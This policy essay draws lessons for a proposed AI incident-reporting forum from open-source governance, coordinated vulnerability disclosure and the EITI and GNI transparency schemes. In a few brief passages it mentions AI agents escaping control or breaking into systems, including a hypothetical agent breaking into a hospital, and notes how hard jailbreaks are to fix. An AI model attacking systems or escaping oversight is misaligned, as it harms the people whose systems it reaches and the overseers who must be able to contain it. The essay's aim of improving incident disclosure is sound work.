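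The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) alone. That is true of the board, where even a platinum company has only one vote, but it does not rule out the eight platinum companies steering the AAIF together. They also fill every seat on the technical committee, which reviews new projects. AAIF records list Anthropic as the committee's chair and Microsoft as co-chair. Neither the hosted projects nor universities have seats of their own, although other Linux Foundation bodies provide them. Anyone can watch the meetings, which the foundation records, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* by Nalley (2026), who works for AWS and chairs the board.

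Under the founding terms, the board decides on money, members and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This leaves Anthropic with more power over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) than its share of board seats suggests. MCP's rules reserve no seats for companies and assign every role to an individual. But the two lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the rules. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life". One is David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, also works there, according to the announcement of his promotion (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

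Four of the two leads and six core maintainers work for Anthropic, and the others include engineers from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under Kubernetes' limit, Anthropic could hold only two of the eight places. A change to the rules needs two thirds of the group, or six votes, so Anthropic's four members could block one by voting together.

There are decent reasons for the arrangement. Many successful projects began with their inventor in charge, and the people who know a protocol best often work where it began. MCP's leads are expected to explain their reasoning in public, and none of the evidence here suggests that they have favoured their employer. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly launched an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. It builds partly on OpenAI's software, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley credits the neutral foundation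 for the collaboration, which is plausible, though both companies also stood to gain from a common format.

The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 members in February to 305 by 22 October, when it announced newcomers including the Gates Foundation and NIST, the US standards agency (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Chinese companies have also joined, including Huawei in February, Alibaba in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and Ant Group in October. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, so the foundation's membership is useful evidence that American and Chinese AI developers will still join the same body if they like what it does.

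Over the same period, the Agentic AI Foundation grew from three projects to ten. In October it accepted four of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Hugging Face's project is a framework for training environments, and Alibaba's is a platform for running agents in isolation. Better tools of this kind would be welcome after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. But the foundation's published membership terms cover fees and benefits, and don't require members to report such an incident. Companies donate protocols because they want everyone to use them, but they have no similar reason to share accounts of how their agents escaped.

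A newer rule addresses dependence on one company. By September 2026 the foundation had created an entry stage for young projects, which Surtani explains in *Catch Them Early* (2026). To move up, a project needs two unaffiliated organisations making serious use of it, contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan accepted by a sponsor from the technical committee. A project that does not apply within 12 months faces a discussion about archiving it. The contribution requirement is easy to meet, since one organisation could do nearly all the work while the other sends an occasional correction, and Surtani admits that the number is a judgement call. He argues more convincingly for acting early, because governance is "cheap to install and expensive to retrofit". The same is true of a forum, whose members will agree on publication rules much more easily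 before any of them has an embarrassing report to withhold.

### Leaving with the code

If Anthropic abused its position in MCP, the other companies could fork the protocol and carry on without Anthropic. The right to fork is the main check on bad leadership in open source. It works even when nobody uses it, because leaders know their contributors can leave.

Redis, a widely used database, shows how quickly developers can take an open-source project elsewhere. On 20 March 2024 the company behind Redis replaced its open-source licence with terms that restricted cloud companies from selling the database as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a copy of the last open version, with backing from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Several experienced Redis developers moved to Valkey, and users could switch easily because the two programs were almost identical. In May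 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. The company had other reasons for doing so, but losing outside developers to Valkey must have been a large one.

The group that forked Redis to create Valkey had a legal right to the code, engineers who understood it, and employers willing to pay those engineers. It could not use the Redis name, so it had to persuade users that Valkey was the database they already knew. Hobbyists with the same complaint could also have legally forked the code, but they would have had much less chance of success.

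Dissenters in a transparency forum would be in a far worse position than the founders of Valkey, whose software worked on its first day because they could copy all the code. Suppose that a third of the members leave because the staff have suppressed a report about an AI agent that broke into a hospital. They could copy the charter, the incident form and everything the forum had published, and open a rival forum the next day. They could not copy the developer's logs, which most of them had never seen, and those who had seen confidential reports would probably have signed an agreement not to take them away. Nor could they make the developer send its next report to the new forum. Developers could also put pressure on both forums by reporting to whichever asked fewer questions.

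The founders could make it slightly easier for dissenters to leave and start a successor forum by publishing the forum's software and incident categories under an open licence. They could also lodge an encrypted copy of every confidential report with a second custodian, such as a court or a public archive, that would release it to a successor under agreed conditions. Companies would dislike this, with some reason, because every extra copy increases the risk of theft. The successor would also receive only the old reports, and would still need a law, a contract or companies' goodwill to obtain new ones.

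### The patient attacker

Apache gives authority to people who have done good work for a long time. In 2024 a programmer discovered that somebody had gained authority over another project, xz, in the same way to sabotage it. Xz is a small set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. It belonged to neither foundation, and one man, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time.

1. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin useful corrections.
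2. In 2022 other accounts, probably accomplices, complained that he was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that xz was an unpaid hobby.
3. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions.
4. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden back door. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Part of the mechanism was missing from the public code that reviewers would normally read and appeared only in the packages for download.
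5. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing something else, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and warned the public on 29 March, before the back door had reached the main stable versions of Linux.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Two weeks after the xz backdoor was disclosed, the OpenJS Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, said it had turned away strangers who were pressing to become maintainers of a popular JavaScript project. A foundation with staff can refuse pushy volunteers more easily than a tired maintainer working alone, so corporate funding does provide some protection. But Jia Tan's contributions were good for about two years, and that record would have looked just as convincing to a committee.

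A forum's confidential reports would be an attractive target for the same method. A reviewer who spent two years improving incident summaries might gain access to descriptions of unfixed flaws. The forum should check the identity of anyone with that access, and require two people from different employers to approve each release of the most sensitive files. Linux was saved because an engineer with no role in xz could take the program apart when it behaved oddly. Even with these checks, nobody outside the forum could examine a secret report that way.

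### Sanctions and the choice of host country

On 18 October 2024 a senior Linux developer removed about a dozen people from the list of maintainers, most of them with Russian email addresses. His note gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason. Torvalds refused to reverse the decision and dismissed many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls. Another maintainer later explained that lawyers had advised against keeping people on the list if their employers were under American sanctions, and he apologised for how the maintainers had handled the removals.

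The maintainers who were removed kept the right to copy Linux, and the Russian government talked of building a separate community around it. But they lost their recognised role in the shared version because of a legal decision that the project's technical rules did not cover. A forum cannot ignore its host country's sanctions either, but it can agree in advance to name the law involved, tell the member the reason for removal, and state what would allow the member to return.

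Publishing everything gives open-source bodies some legal protection that a forum would not have. The United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, yet Huawei can belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, partly because American export rules generally do not cover published information. A confidential warning about an unfixed flaw is not published, so an American developer might need a licence to send it to Huawei, even if Huawei's customers were in danger. The forum would therefore want a general permission for safety warnings before the first emergency.

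The organisation behind RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows, tried to reduce this kind of risk by moving from Delaware to Switzerland. Members outside the United States feared that American politics would disrupt their work, although no American rule had yet done so. The organisation announced the move in November 2019 and completed it in March 2020. Swiss law now governs its membership and board.

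RISC-V International's American members remained subject to US law after the organisation moved to Switzerland. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict American companies from working with Chinese ones on RISC-V, which the department could consider wherever the organisation had its office. Switzerland also has its own sanctions and has adopted most of the European Union's measures against Russia. A forum in Geneva could admit a Chinese developer without US government approval, but an engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco would still need legal advice before telling that developer how an attack worked.

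## Software vulnerability disclosure

Open-source developers do nearly all their work in public, but most of them keep a serious security flaw secret for a few days or weeks. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the developers fix it under an embargo, and everyone publishes on an agreed date.

### From private report to public record

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in Linux that lets any user of a machine take full control of it. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, she emails the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and usually copies a small private security team. She must include a way to reproduce the flaw, because the developers do not treat a flaw as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. They prefer to release a fix as soon as it works,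 but she or an affected company can ask them to hold it for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while companies test it and prepare to install it widely.

Most hospitals get Linux through a distribution, such as Debian or Red Hat, which packages the kernel with other software. Once a fix exists, the researcher can therefore send the details to linux-distros, a private mailing list for the distributions' security staff, and propose a publication date. On that date the distributions release their updates and she explains the flaw on a public list. An identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same number.

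After a Linux fix is published, a hospital that runs Linux is still exposed until its staff install the update. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the fix changed, and may exploit the flaw before the hospital has updated.

### The linux-distros list

Openwall, a small security project, hosts the list and publishes its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. An embargo may last at most 14 days from the first message, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. A distribution must meet nine conditions to join. Among other things, it needs users outside its organisation, a public record of at least a year of fixing flaws within ten days of publication, and someone trusted to vouch for its representative. The ten-day condition keeps out slow distributions, whose users would gain little from a week's warning. A distribution must also do a share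 of the list's work, and Openwall discusses applications in public.

Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users and, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential servers. They may not tell customers, or even colleagues in another part of the company. A member that leaks information must tell the reporter and the list at once, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. When the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too, but may withhold a working exploit a while longer.

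The list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days, according to Openwall (2026). Some embargoes exceeded the limit. The longest lasted almost 58 days. The sender of that report had asked for 90 days, and it later appeared in public under the label "AI slop".

A transparency forum could adopt the principle behind the entry conditions and give early warning only to those who can act on it. For example, a hospital that can switch off a dangerous agent would qualify, while a minister who only wants to be informed would have to wait.

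### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams in different organisations need a quick way to tell one another how widely information may be shared. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender applies. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the current version, in force since August 2022 (FIRST, 2022). According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that version renamed the white label "clear" and made official a stricter form of amber that many people already used.

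| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI forum |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange | A working attack, shown to the engineers who must stop it |
| Amber + strict | The recipient's organisation, where people need to know | Logs of an agent's break-in, sent to a government institute |
| Amber | The same, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | A warning that a security firm passes to its hospitals |
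| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | Advice for security staff at all hospitals |
| Clear | Anyone | The final incident report |

A recipient who wants to share a message more widely has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force, but they work because people who ignore them stop receiving messages. The sender alone chooses the label, and it has no expiry date, so a developer could keep an embarrassing report marked red indefinitely. The linux-distros list treats its messages as a restricted form of amber, but adds a deadline after which they become public. Such a deadline would be at least as important to an AI forum as the labels.

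### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Jann Horn, of Google's security team Project Zero, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about a weakness in a technique processors use to save time. A processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory, which a hostile program can use to reconstruct passwords and other data it is not allowed to read. Researchers named the two main attacks Spectre and Meltdown. Other teams, including one at Graz University of Technology, found them independently within months.

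No single company could fix the problem, so the chip makers and Google brought in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some large Linux companies. The group set publication for 9 January 2018. The planned embargo was about seven months, compared with the 90 days Project Zero normally allowed and the 14 days linux-distros allowed.

Most smaller cloud companies got no advance warning, although their business depends on keeping customers' data separate. Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, a smaller provider, complained publicly about the head start given to larger rivals. After the news broke, several small providers pooled what they knew in a chat channel. FreeBSD, a free operating system, was told only in late December, and its relative OpenBSD was not told at all. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, called this selective disclosure. The big Linux companies had early notice, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux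 developer, said later in 2018 that Intel had kept them from talking to one another until the last week of December, so they had written separate fixes.

News of the Meltdown vulnerability leaked through Linux's public code. In late 2017, developers rushed through a large change that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and the developers gave no convincing reason for the hurry. On 26 December, an AMD engineer posted a patch exempting AMD's chips and described the kind of memory access that those chips blocked. Bloggers and the news site The Register had connected these clues by 2 January. A researcher in Amsterdam reproduced Meltdown the next day, and the companies published that evening, six days earlier than planned.

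The US government learned of the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws from the news. Intel had already told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, according to The Wall Street Journal. Intel explained the delay to Congress by saying it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators complained that Beijing could have found out before Washington, though nobody has shown that it did. That concern has grown since 2021, when Chinese rules began requiring companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Under such rules, a forum that warned a Chinese developer about a flaw in its model might also be warning the Chinese state.

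In 2017, the companies with the most to lose from publication of the hardware flaws decided who would be told about them early, and mostly chose their largest customers and partners. Linux developers responded in 2019 with a written procedure that lets named people from rival companies work together on a fix for such flaws. It is better to settle the list of recipients before an emergency. A forum could let small cloud providers and hospitals apply in advance under public conditions, and let its staff add a recipient whom the developer had overlooked.

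### CVE and its single contract

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started the CVE programme in 1999 because security companies were using different names for the same flaws. Hundreds of organisations now issue CVE identifiers, including Microsoft, the Linux kernel team and national security agencies. Each covers a defined area, often its own products, and follows common rules on what counts as a single flaw and what the public record must contain. A company that issues identifiers for its own products has a reason to deny that a flaw exists. If it does, the finder can take the case to a higher authority in the programme, which can issue the identifier itself and mark the record as disputed.

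The same arrangement could work for AI incidents. Developers, government institutes and hospital associations could each assign numbers, so that a hospital in Nairobi and a developer in San Francisco would know they were discussing the same agent. The right to overrule a developer that refuses to assign a number would matter more than the numbering itself.

The programme's weak point was its funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its contract with CISA would lapse the next day, but CISA extended it that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension ran only until 16 March 2026, according to The Record. A CISA official later called the episode a paperwork "workflow issue" and said that the agency had never meant to stop paying (CPO Magazine). Even if that is true, security teams around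 the world had spent a day planning for the loss of a system that depended on one US agency renewing a contract on time.

Members of CVE's board announced a CVE Foundation to make the programme independent of any single government. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database, a Luxembourg centre started a decentralised numbering system, and private firms reserved blocks of identifiers. CISA responded with a roadmap that rejected privatisation. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA has since renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry that caused the alarm, and the money is reportedly now a protected line in its budget. A daily.dev summary of the article adds that even board members do not know the contract's terms.

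The CVE programme is safer than it was, but it still depends on one government. The alternatives would limit the disruption if it collapsed. But if they grew into real rivals, each flaw would again have two or three numbers, which is the confusion CVE was set up to end. A forum would do better to have several governments fund it from the start than to add them after a crisis.

### More reports than repairs

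VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Zero Day Clock points out that part of the longer-term growth has occurred because more organisations are now allowed to issue identifiers. Attackers still use only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, but because that share has held steady while the total has doubled, defenders face twice as many exploited flaws. A hospital's security staff do not know in advance which flaws those will be.

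Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's Claude models to search important software for flaws, and it has reported far more flaws than maintainers have fixed. In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the company's public ledger of flaws found in open-source projects and counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 fixed out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). The higher count of fixes includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

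The higher figure seems fairer, and the trend is mixed. In May the dashboard showed 97 fixed out of 1,596, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). The share fixed doubled in under six months, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number waiting for a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports were also new, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some of those still waiting probably don't describe real flaws.

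People need to check the possible vulnerabilities that AI models find. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent of those real. Anthropic says it holds confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. In October it began offering unchecked findings to open-source projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026), which leaves the checking to the projects' maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

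AI has been less help with repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom succeeded fully. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed how the program behaved. Six hard cases are little evidence of how models handle routine ones, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to read every patch. Large companies can hire people to do that, but volunteers cannot. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release after the project began (Anthropic).

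### When strangers find the same flaw

An embargo helps only while attackers don't know about the bug, and AI shortens that time. The Linux security team has found that several researchers using AI tools often report the same bug on the same day. Linus Torvalds called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware), and the kernel's rules now require anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public. The finder should still withhold the working exploit and offer it to the maintainers privately. Curl made a narrower change in October and now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity bugs only in public.

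Torvalds's argument is strong for flaws that anyone could find with a public model. The kernel's rule applies equally to flaws that only an unreleased model can find, but the argument is weaker for these because attackers may be months away from discovering them.

The embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag failed quickly even without that rule. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw to the Linux developers, who agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026. On 7 May, someone unaware of the embargo published an attack after spotting the weakness in a public code change, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Kim had written to linux-distros that afternoon, and within four hours he published everything at the maintainers' request, although no patch was ready (InfoQ, 2026). Because the attack was already public, further secrecy would have withheld information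 only from defenders.

When reports arrive faster than developers can fix the flaws, a fixed deadline leads to unfixed flaws being published, while a flexible one keeps flaws secret even when others are about to find them. It is therefore better to act before a report is sent. KIberblick runs its own small AI scanner and checks each finding before sending it. It says it has reported 120 flaws and that developers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Checking limits how many flaws it can report, but maintainers can only fix so many anyway. An AI forum that invited reports of near misses from every user of every model could also receive more than it could handle, and would need to pay for reviewers before it began accepting them.

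### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Some AI flaws are ordinary software flaws. In March 2026 researchers used linux-distros to report a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and published it two weeks later. Existing channels can handle cases like this without a new forum.

A jailbreak is harder to fix than a software vulnerability. The developer can train the model to refuse a particular prompt or add a filter, but a reworded prompt may still work. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot make them update it. An embargo on publishing the jailbreak might therefore never end if it had to last until the problem was solved.

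A dangerous capability may have no fix. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer can restrict who uses it, but retraining it to remove its knowledge of virology could ruin it for vaccine research. Secrecy can still give defenders time. Project Glasswing worked partly this way, since Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. Like Spectre, it raised the question of who should be included. Because a fix may never come, an embargo on a capability should end on a set date or when named defenders have finished a specified task. The forum could then disclose that the capability exists but keep the method secret permanently. The Linux security team does something similar, keeping its private discussions confidential even after releasing a fix.

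The larger difference is that outsiders can confirm a bug in Linux more easily than a harmful tendency in a closed model. Anyone with a copy of Linux can run the researcher's test and see whether she is right. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, outsiders cannot inspect the logs or the internal version, and the developer can change the model overnight. A harmful tendency may also appear only once in a thousand runs. Under the kernel's rule that a bug that cannot be reproduced is not a security bug, a developer could close nearly any such report by saying it could not reproduce the behaviour. A forum would have to start the disclosure period when the report arrived, whether or not the developer agreed with it, and send a validator with access to the model and its logs.

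For each finding, Anthropic's ledger lists a hash, a short string computed from the full details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing one word of the details would change the hash, so readers can later check that Anthropic has not rewritten them. The same method would help the validator. A developer could lodge the hash of an incident report with the forum on the day it wrote the report, without revealing its contents. If the agent's break-in at a hospital came to light a year later, the forum could demand the report and check that it was the original. The hash would not show whether the report was accurate, and the method would not help if the developer had never written a report.

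## The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative and the Global Network Initiative

More than 50 countries take part in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which dates from 2002. In these countries, oil and mining companies publish what they paid the government, the government publishes what it received, and an accountant compares the two to check whether the companies' reports are true.

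The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a group of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. It has no second set of records to compare, so it relies on assessors who visit the companies and examine how they respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as GNI's companies, since most of the evidence about them is on their own computers.

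### Matching two sets of books

Suppose three companies pump oil in one country and report these payments, in millions of dollars. The figures are invented.

| Company | Company says it paid | Government says it received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Delta | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Coastal | 40 | 43 | -3 |
| Total | 240 | 228 | 12 |

The accountant checks each company separately, because Coastal's difference offsets part of Delta's in the total. She asks both sides for receipts. Coastal had paid $3 million late and counted it in the previous year. Delta had paid $5 million on 30 December, which the treasury recorded in January. Delta had paid the other $10 million to the state oil company, which never passed the money on. The accountant publishes the $10 million gap, and a prosecutor, member of parliament or journalist can then ask where the money went.

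This method catches a false figure only if the two sides report different figures. If Delta and a minister agreed to record $65 million and share the rest, the books would match. They would also match if Delta shipped oil that neither side recorded. A third source can sometimes help. Cameroon declared gold exports of 22 kilograms for 2023, but the United Arab Emirates recorded imports of more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon, nearly 700 times as much, according to *L'ITIE lance son sommet à Bruxelles sur la transparence des ressources naturelles* (Cambier, 2026). Some of that gold may have come from neighbouring countries and been labelled as Cameroonian by smugglers, but customs officers in the Emirates had no obvious reason to understate imports from Cameroon.

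EITI reporting in Nigeria uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties, according to research cited in Fenton Villar's *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*. But he notes that some governments have not acted on auditors' recommendations, even after serious irregularities.

### National groups and validation

Each EITI country has a national group of government officials, companies and civil society organisations that oversees the reporting. Fenton Villar cites a criticism by MSI Integrity, a research group that studies such bodies, that the government can weaken this check by choosing friendly members. Even a properly chosen group may be incomplete. *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026), a study for Germany's development ministry (BMZ), found that Chinese companies were often missing from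 these groups. An AI forum without Chinese developers would have the same gap.

EITI's staff check each country's work every few years, in a process called validation. EITI (2025) sets out the current procedure:

1. The national group submits its evidence, and the secretariat asks the public how well the government, companies and civil society are taking part.
2. A validation team from the secretariat scores each requirement from 0 to 100 and drafts a report.
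3. The national group has four weeks to respond.
4. A committee of the international board reviews the result, and the board makes the final decision. The documents then become public.

A country's overall score is the average of three parts (stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes), plus up to three points for effectiveness. If a country scores below 50, the board suspends it until it improves. The board must also suspend a country with a much higher score if it gets a "poor" mark on government, company or civil society engagement. For example, a country that scores 25 on civil society engagement and 90 on everything else still averages about 85, which counts as "very good", but the board must suspend it. A forum could use the same safeguard so that a developer that shuts out evaluators cannot make up for it by publishing excellent documents.

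The procedure has two weak points. The secretariat helps countries prepare for validation and then assesses them, although different teams do the two jobs. It also gives priority to comments agreed by the national group over comments from individuals. Under the rules, staff should consider whether some members could not get their views into the group's response, but a critic whom the government kept out of the group is still at a disadvantage.

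Praise during a validation also needs careful reading. In August 2026, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that the assessors had spent five days in the country and commended its progress, but the account came from a spokesperson for the Nigerian body under assessment. The assessors still had to write their draft, which Arise TV's *EITI assessors commend Nigeria's progress in extractive sector transparency* said they had promised within three weeks.

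Late reporting also leads to suspension. A country has two years after the end of a financial year to publish its figures, and the board expels ("delists") it if a suspension for lateness lasts more than a year. Guyana missed the deadline for its 2020 figures. According to Kaieteur News, its government blamed the national group for holding up the accountant's terms of reference. Guyana's minister appealed, but the board found no new evidence in his letter and upheld the suspension (Kaieteur News, 2023). Guyana later published the figures, and its suspension was lifted. A forum could copy the automatic penalty, with much shorter deadlines.

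### Thirteen votes out of 21

EITI's international board has a chair, nine members from countries, six from companies and five from civil society. At most three of the nine can come from "supporting" countries, such as donors, and the others represent countries that publish EITI reports. The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, EITI's articles (EITI, 2023) require 13 votes in favour, including those of at least a third of the members from each constituency and at least a third of those from the reporting countries.

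The table shows what this means if all 21 members vote and six of the country members represent reporting countries.

| Group | Seats | Votes a decision needs from it | Members who can block together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Reporting countries only | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Civil society | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Whole board, any mix | 21 | 13 | 9 |

Under a simple majority rule, 11 votes would pass a decision, and any two constituencies could overrule the third. Countries and companies have 15 votes together, countries and civil society have 14, and companies and civil society have 11. Under EITI's rule, no two constituencies can pass anything without support from the third. The nine countries could still win with only two companies and two civil society members, even if everyone else objected.

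The rule therefore protects minorities mainly by letting them block decisions. Four civil society members, less than a fifth of the board, could stop the board from lifting a suspension. But five of the six reporting countries could also stop it from suspending one of their own, even if all 16 other members wanted to. Because a quorum requires at least one supporting country, the two or three members from those countries and their alternates could block any decision by staying away.

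A forum of governments, developers and civil society could use this rule for its budget and charter, but not for publishing incident reports, because the developers could block publication by voting together. The founders should also protect the rule from amendment. EITI's full membership can amend the articles with two thirds of the members present, and the amendment clause does not repeat the requirement for a third of each constituency.

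### Azerbaijan and the United States leave

Azerbaijan was the first country to meet the EITI's original standard, in 2009. Its government later jailed activists and made it very hard for independent groups to receive foreign money. The EITI board downgraded the country in 2015 and suspended it in March 2017 because civil society could not take part freely. Azerbaijan withdrew the next day. Despite the withdrawal, European development banks approved large loans for its gas pipeline within about a year.

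The United States stopped reporting that November. The Interior Department said American law prevented it from fully meeting the standard. Companies had been free to keep their tax payments confidential, and ExxonMobil and Chevron, both represented on the national group, had declined to disclose theirs. Earlier in the year, Congress had repealed a rule that would have required oil and mining companies to publish their payments to governments. The United States said it would remain a supporting country, so it could still encourage poorer countries to report under the scheme without doing so itself.

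Azerbaijan and the United States left EITI for different reasons. EITI enforced its rules against Azerbaijan and lost a member, which was probably better than certifying a country that jailed its critics. The United States lacked a domestic law requiring companies to disclose. A forum whose main developers are American would depend heavily on the same kind of law.

### Has corruption fallen?

Countries choose whether to join EITI, which makes its effect hard to measure. A reforming government might join and reduce corruption at the same time, even if membership had no effect. Most researchers also rely on surveys of perceived corruption, because nobody can count bribes directly. Those perceptions could improve when a government announces that it is joining, before anything else changes.

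Fenton Villar used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in members' corruption scores with changes in non-members' scores and giving more weight to non-members that had resembled the members at the start. His index combines answers from 17 international surveys and allows better comparisons over time than the indices in most earlier work. He found that members' scores improved significantly relative to non-members' scores, most clearly in countries that fully complied with the standard. The weighting accounts for differences he could measure at the start, but not for a reforming government that took office later.

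*The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America* (López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini, 2020) compares each of five countries with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of others whose corruption scores had moved in the same way as its own before it joined the EITI. The study found no substantial fall in corruption after joining in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru or Trinidad and Tobago, although perceived corruption among officials in Trinidad and Tobago fell once it became a candidate.

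The same method gave a better result for Zambia. In *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption*, Fenton Villar and Papyrakis found a significant fall in corruption there, with a much stronger effect in the early stages. The timing could mean that preparing to join brought quick reforms, or that the announcement impressed survey respondents.

The German study supports EITI less strongly than it appears to. It used a separate regression for each country to test whether perceived corruption was lower in its years of membership. Of 57 countries, 17 had a statistically significant improvement and two had a significant deterioration. But the study used only about 15 yearly observations per country and no comparison group of non-members. For foreign investment, six of 55 countries had a significant increase and two had a significant decrease.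 Guyana had one of the strongest results, but ExxonMobil had discovered a huge oil field there in 2015, two years before Guyana joined, so investment would have risen without EITI. The study describes its results as correlations.

There is even less evidence on revenue. The Nigerian audits found missing money, but a government's total oil income depends so much on the oil price that the effect of publishing accounts is hard to isolate. CMI's *Has the EITI been successful?*, a review of 50 evaluations, concluded that the initiative had spread the norm of transparency and made disclosure routine, but that its effect on development remained unproven. 3ie (2019), which maps research on development programmes, also called the evidence on transparency schemes in this industry sparse. EITI has clearly succeeded in getting figures published, but whether officials steal less as a result probably depends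 on whether a court or a parliament acts on those figures.

### What the Global Network Initiative's assessors can see

Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao, in 2005. After public anger and hearings in Congress, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, academics and investors to found the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. Members promise to resist government demands that violate users' rights to privacy and free expression, as far as the law allows.

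Suppose a government orders an email company to hand over a journalist's messages. GNI expects the company to check that the order is lawful, ask for it in writing, interpret it narrowly and challenge it if it seems improper. Every few years, an outside assessor examines whether the company does this. The company picks the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the work. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and reviews a sample of real cases. GNI's board reads the assessor's report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time.

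Companies may withhold legal advice, trade secrets, users' personal information and anything the law forbids them to reveal. The last category matters most because the most intrusive government demands are often secret. In the first full round of assessments, published in January 2014, assessors could not examine secret American surveillance orders to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. GNI acknowledged the gap in its public report, but its board still found all three companies compliant.

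The board also passed every company in the next two rounds, including all 11 in the round that covered 2018 and 2019. The companies may have deserved to pass, since "good faith" is an easy standard to meet and firms with poor practices seldom join. But company representatives fill half the board's seats, and the public gets only a summary of each assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company earned its pass or the board was lenient. A GNI assessor can get information that a questionnaire like the OECD's cannot, by asking to see what the company did in a particular case.

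### Two groups that resigned

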